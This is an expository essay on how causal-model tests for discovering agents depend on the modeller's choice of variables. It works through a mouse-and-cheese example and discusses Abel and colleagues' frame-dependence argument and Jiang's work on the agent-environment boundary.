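The mouse's three variables, its choice (D), its position (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U), have seven non-empty subsets. When the modeller drops a variable, the remaining mechanisms absorb its influence. Without position, the mouse's choice directly affects whether it gets the cheese, and going right succeeds 70% of the time. The table shows the result of the test for each subset, starting from the original ice and cheese.

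| Recorded | What the experimenter changes | Response | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, X, U | cheese moves, q from 0.9 to 0.1 | mouse goes left | D | U |
| D, U | success rate of going right, from 70% to 30% | mouse goes left | D | U |
| D, X | ice, p from 0.75 to 0.25 | mouse goes left | D | X |
| X, U | cheese moves, q from 0.9 to 0.1 | mouse ends up on the right in 25% of runs, not 75% | X | U |
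| D | nothing else to change | none | none | none |
| X | nothing else to change | none | none | none |
| U | nothing else to change | none | none | none |

A terminal arrow needs two mechanisms, so a subset with only one variable can never contain an agent. Each of the four larger subsets contains exactly one agent. In all four, the earliest recorded variable is the decision, the latest is the utility, and the terminal arrow runs from the utility's mechanism to the decision's. No subset makes the cheese the decision and the mouse's move the utility. Position, like the thermometer, takes all three labels, depending on the subset.

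Where the agent's boundary falls depends on which variables the modeller records. When the modeller records only position and cheese, the thing that adapts is the whole process that puts the mouse on a square, including the ice. If p, the chance that the mouse moves the way it chose, falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse heads left and still ends up on the right in 75% of runs, so the change can't be seen in these two variables. When the modeller records only choice and position, the cheese's usual location shows up only as an apparent preference for the right-hand square.

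The test's result for those two subsets also depends on background conditions that the modeller hasn't recorded. If the modeller records choice and position, and the cheese is on each side half the time, the mouse doesn't care where it lands, so it ignores changes to the ice and the test finds no agent. The test also finds no agent if the modeller records position and cheese, and the ice makes the mouse land on a random side, because moving the cheese can't change where the mouse ends up. The two subsets that contain both D and U don't have this weakness, because the experimenter can change everything between the choice and the cheese.

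Even D's label depends on which variables are chosen. D is always the decision here only because nothing before it is on the list. Suppose the modeller adds N, the nerve signal that the mouse's brain sends to its legs. When the cheese moves, the rule behind the signal changes, but the legs follow the signal in the same way as before. N is now the decision, and D, the direction in which the mouse sets off, is a chance variable.

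### Four ways to depend on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this relativity extends beyond causal graphs, and that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame. Almost all of them work at Google DeepMind, and one, Jonathan Richens, also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*. They take four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work and argue that an observer has to make some commitment before checking each one.

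- An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be, and a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not. Abel and colleagues rely here on the journal version of *Discovering Agents*, which states that discovering an agent is relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model".
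- An agent has goals. But every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. An observer needs a further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts. In 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A network that runs to wherever it sees cheese changes its output when its input changes, but it always gives the same output for the same input. An observer has to decide whether that counts.

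Abel and colleagues use the adaptation test as evidence about the source of action, but it shows whether the rule behind an action changes for the sake of the action's effects, which has more to do with goals and adaptation. For both of those conditions, the test leaves the observer less to decide. Abel and colleagues say that goals can't be determined from behaviour without intervention, and the adaptation test intervenes. The broken thermostat keeps choosing 20° whatever an experimenter does to the heater or the room, so by this test it has no goal. For adaptation, only a change in a mechanism variable counts, although the modeller still chooses which variables are mechanisms.

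Their claim about the source of action is that in some cases one plausible choice of causal variables identifies an agent and another rules one out. The actor with the frozen critic is a better example of this than the thermometer or the mouse, since it counts as an agent only if the graph includes the critic's predictions. The thermometer doesn't establish the claim because all three modellers find an agent, and the mouse's subsets don't because nobody looking for an agent would record only one variable.

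MacDermott and colleagues give a simpler example in their essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group. If Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a graph of the sprinkler and the grass, but he might still have some in a graph that included walking around his garden. Here the graph with no agent leaves out the options that still work, whereas in the previous example it leaves out the actor's goal.

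Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the observer's commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger word than "relative".

### Quantities that move with the boundary

For the boundary condition, Abel and colleagues draw on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), a paper on reinforcement learning theory. Programs that learn video games from the screen often shrink the picture first, and we can treat this step as part of the game or part of the player. The program plays the same way in either case, but several of the quantities that theorists use to analyse it depend on the choice.

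Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations and only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. A program that can't tell the situations apart predicts 0.5 for both. These predictions are wrong if we treat A and B as two states of the environment, but exactly right if we treat the difference between them as chance, because there is then a single state with an average reward of 0.5.

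Nothing about the program, its data or its earnings differs between the two descriptions. Yet with unlimited data, a standard guarantee says that its average reward is at least

(best possible reward) − 2 × √(average squared error).

When the difference between A and B counts as chance, this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which is what the program earns. When A and B count as separate states, it is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward here is below zero.

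Jiang lists quantities that depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment, including the value of each state, the best policy, and the reward that policy earns. The average reward of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, because anyone can measure that reward by running the policy from the start.

The same split appears with the mouse. A mouse that always goes right gets the cheese in 70% of runs, however we describe its world. The best possible result depends on which variables we let a policy respond to. If it can respond to neither the slips nor the cheese's location in each run, the best result is 70%. If it can respond to each slip in advance, the mouse can always land on the right, and the best result is 90%. If it can also respond to the cheese's location, the best result is 100%. The mouse's regret is therefore 0, 20 or 30 percentage points, although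 its behaviour never changes. Any measure that uses regret to grade how well a system adapts also depends on the choice of variables, and so does the assumption that agents play optimally.

Here a causal graph has an advantage over the models that Jiang examines. An experimenter can check whether the mouse can respond to a slip before it happens, and draw an arrow from the slip to the mouse's decision only if it can. But the experimenter can do this check only if the modeller has included the slip as a variable.

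Jiang proposes rewriting the theory so that its assumptions and guarantees are the same under every boundary. In the example with A and B, the rewritten guarantee is 0.5 under both descriptions. Jiang doesn't think theorists should always insist on this, because analyses that depend on the boundary make stronger assumptions and so are easier to work with.

### A world made of places

The mouse and thermometer examples use convenient variables. Calling a variable "the direction the mouse chooses" nearly identifies the decision before the experiment starts. A less helpful description would divide a simulated world, such as the one in the video game Minecraft, into a grid and give each location a variable for its contents at each moment. Agents move around, so no single location is the agent.

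Suppose two mice live on the grid, one wanting cheese and the other a nest, and the modeller also records whether each has found what it wants. A location's mechanism determines how its next contents depend on what is there and nearby now, so it has to include the habits of any mouse that might step there. If someone changes where the cheese usually is, the first mouse learns new routes, which changes the mechanisms of all the locations it might pass through. Because these changes help the mouse get the cheese, the test would label each of those locations a decision.

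The same mechanisms also include the nest-seeking mouse's habits, so terminal arrows run from the nest to those mechanisms too. These arrows link all the locations, so Algorithm 2 would report one agent, spread across the grid, that wants both cheese and a nest.

A modeller could fix this by building better variables out of the grid, such as "where the first mouse goes next". But defining that variable means following the first mouse from place to place, so the modeller must already know which pieces of the world make up the mouse. That is easy with an animal, because people can see where it ends. It is much harder with a firm or a program that runs on many machines, where a test for an agent's boundary would be most useful. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms start after somebody has already worked out which pieces belong together and defined the variables.

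### Relative is not the same as arbitrary

The abstract of the 2022 version of *Discovering Agents* announced an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The abstract of the 2023 journal article (reproduced in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*) adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", which makes the set of variables an explicit starting point.

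The answers can depend on which variables we choose without being arbitrary. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the carriage and perhaps 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but once we choose a reference, we can measure it. Similarly, a modeller who records the positions of the mouse and the cheese can't decide to call the mouse's position a chance variable, because moving the cheese will change where the mouse ends up.

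A modeller also can't create an agent by picking variables from a system that has none. The pond, like the mouse system, has three variables and seven non-empty subsets. Its mechanisms are independent, so none of the subsets contains an agent, whereas every subset of two or more variables in the mouse system contains one. The labels therefore don't depend only on the modeller's taste.

Kenton and colleagues' rule about missing variables lets anyone who has the full graph predict the labels in a smaller one, much as physicists can convert a speed from one frame of reference to another. Unlike the speed conversion, the rule works in only one direction. From the position and cheese variables alone, nobody could work out that the mouse picks a direction and sometimes slips.

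Abel and colleagues are right that nothing in a system determines which variables an observer must use. It doesn't follow that every choice is equally good, and they describe how to choose a frame as an open question.

### Can a principle choose the variables?

Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include only variables that they know how to measure and change. They also say that each variable should represent something that matters, either because it gives an agent a means of influence or because it is valuable in itself. A variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and the variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

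The requirement that variables be logically independent excludes the simplest version of the grid. A real mouse can't be in the left-hand and right-hand squares at once, so an experimenter can't set "mouse on the left" and "mouse on the right" separately, as the search for arrows requires. In a simulation, an engineer may be able to add a second copy of the mouse, in which case the objection no longer applies. All seven subsets of the mouse's variables are consistent with the advice.

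Philosophers have had the same difficulty with causation in general. James Woodward's interventionist account defines a cause much as Pearl defines influence. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the account lacks effective constraints on which variables to use. As a result, it either gives no reason to prefer the high-level explanations of biology or psychology to low-level ones, or favours the high-level ones too strongly. The adaptation test is also built from interventions and has the same gap, because nothing in it favours the mouse's choice of direction over the nerve signal that came before it.

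Some philosophers and statisticians hold that interventions on a variable should be well defined. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses this constraint using the example of total cholesterol. As *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* explains, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds that have opposite effects on heart disease, so studies that raise the total in different ways can reach opposite conclusions. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* attributes the problem to the variable itself, because the ambiguity would remain even in a study with no random error.

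This constraint would exclude some descriptions of the mouse's world. Suppose a modeller records only whether the right-hand square is occupied, by either the mouse or the cheese. If an experimenter makes it occupied by carrying the mouse there, the mouse gets the cheese 90% of the time. If the experimenter puts the cheese there instead, a mouse that heads right gets it 75% of the time. The variable mixes two things with different effects. The mouse's position doesn't have this problem, because once the mouse is in the right-hand square, its chance of finding cheese is 90%, whether it meant to go there or slipped. The constraint removes variables that mix effects in this way, but it leaves all seven subsets in place.

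*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* instead justifies the choice by modelling practice, which is limited by the available measurements, data and techniques. It calls these limits the "tyranny of availability". Most researchers probably do choose this way. In the adaptation test, an experimenter with a camera would then place the mouse's decision in its movement, and one with electrodes would place it in the nerve signal. They would agree about the cheese, but where the agent begins would depend on their equipment.

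Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could guide the choice of frame, with the modeller choosing the one that predicts or explains best. This principle separates some of the subsets of variables in the mouse example. A modeller who records only choice and position concludes that the mouse likes the right-hand square. This predicts every response to the ice as long as the cheese usually stays on the right, but it fails if the cheese moves, because the mouse then tries to reach the left. The graph with all three variables predicts both kinds of response.

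An experimenter could also use the adaptation test to check their choice of variables, by adding variables at both ends of the model and seeing whether the labels change. Suppose they add a variable for whether the mouse is full, which depends on whether it got the cheese, and then supply cheese that isn't filling. If the mouse stops caring where the cheese is, fullness was the goal, and the cheese becomes a chance variable. If the mouse keeps adapting to the cheese even when cheese no longer leads to anything else, cheese remains a utility variable however many later variables the experimenter adds.

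Adding the nerve signal to the model moves the decision label from the mouse's movement to the signal. Also adding the daylight in the room doesn't move the label again, because daylight doesn't change when the cheese moves. A label that stays in place after such additions doesn't depend on where the modeller stopped adding variables.

This procedure can find the ends of a path, but it can't determine how finely to divide the path between them, such as a nerve signal that involves many cells. It also requires the modeller to think of the right variables to add.

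The modeller's purpose can settle some of the remaining choices of variables. An analyst who wants to know whether a recommendation system steers people's opinions has to include those opinions in the graph. Without them, the test can still find an agent that picks articles to get clicks, but no experiment on the remaining variables would reveal whether it gets those clicks partly by changing opinions.
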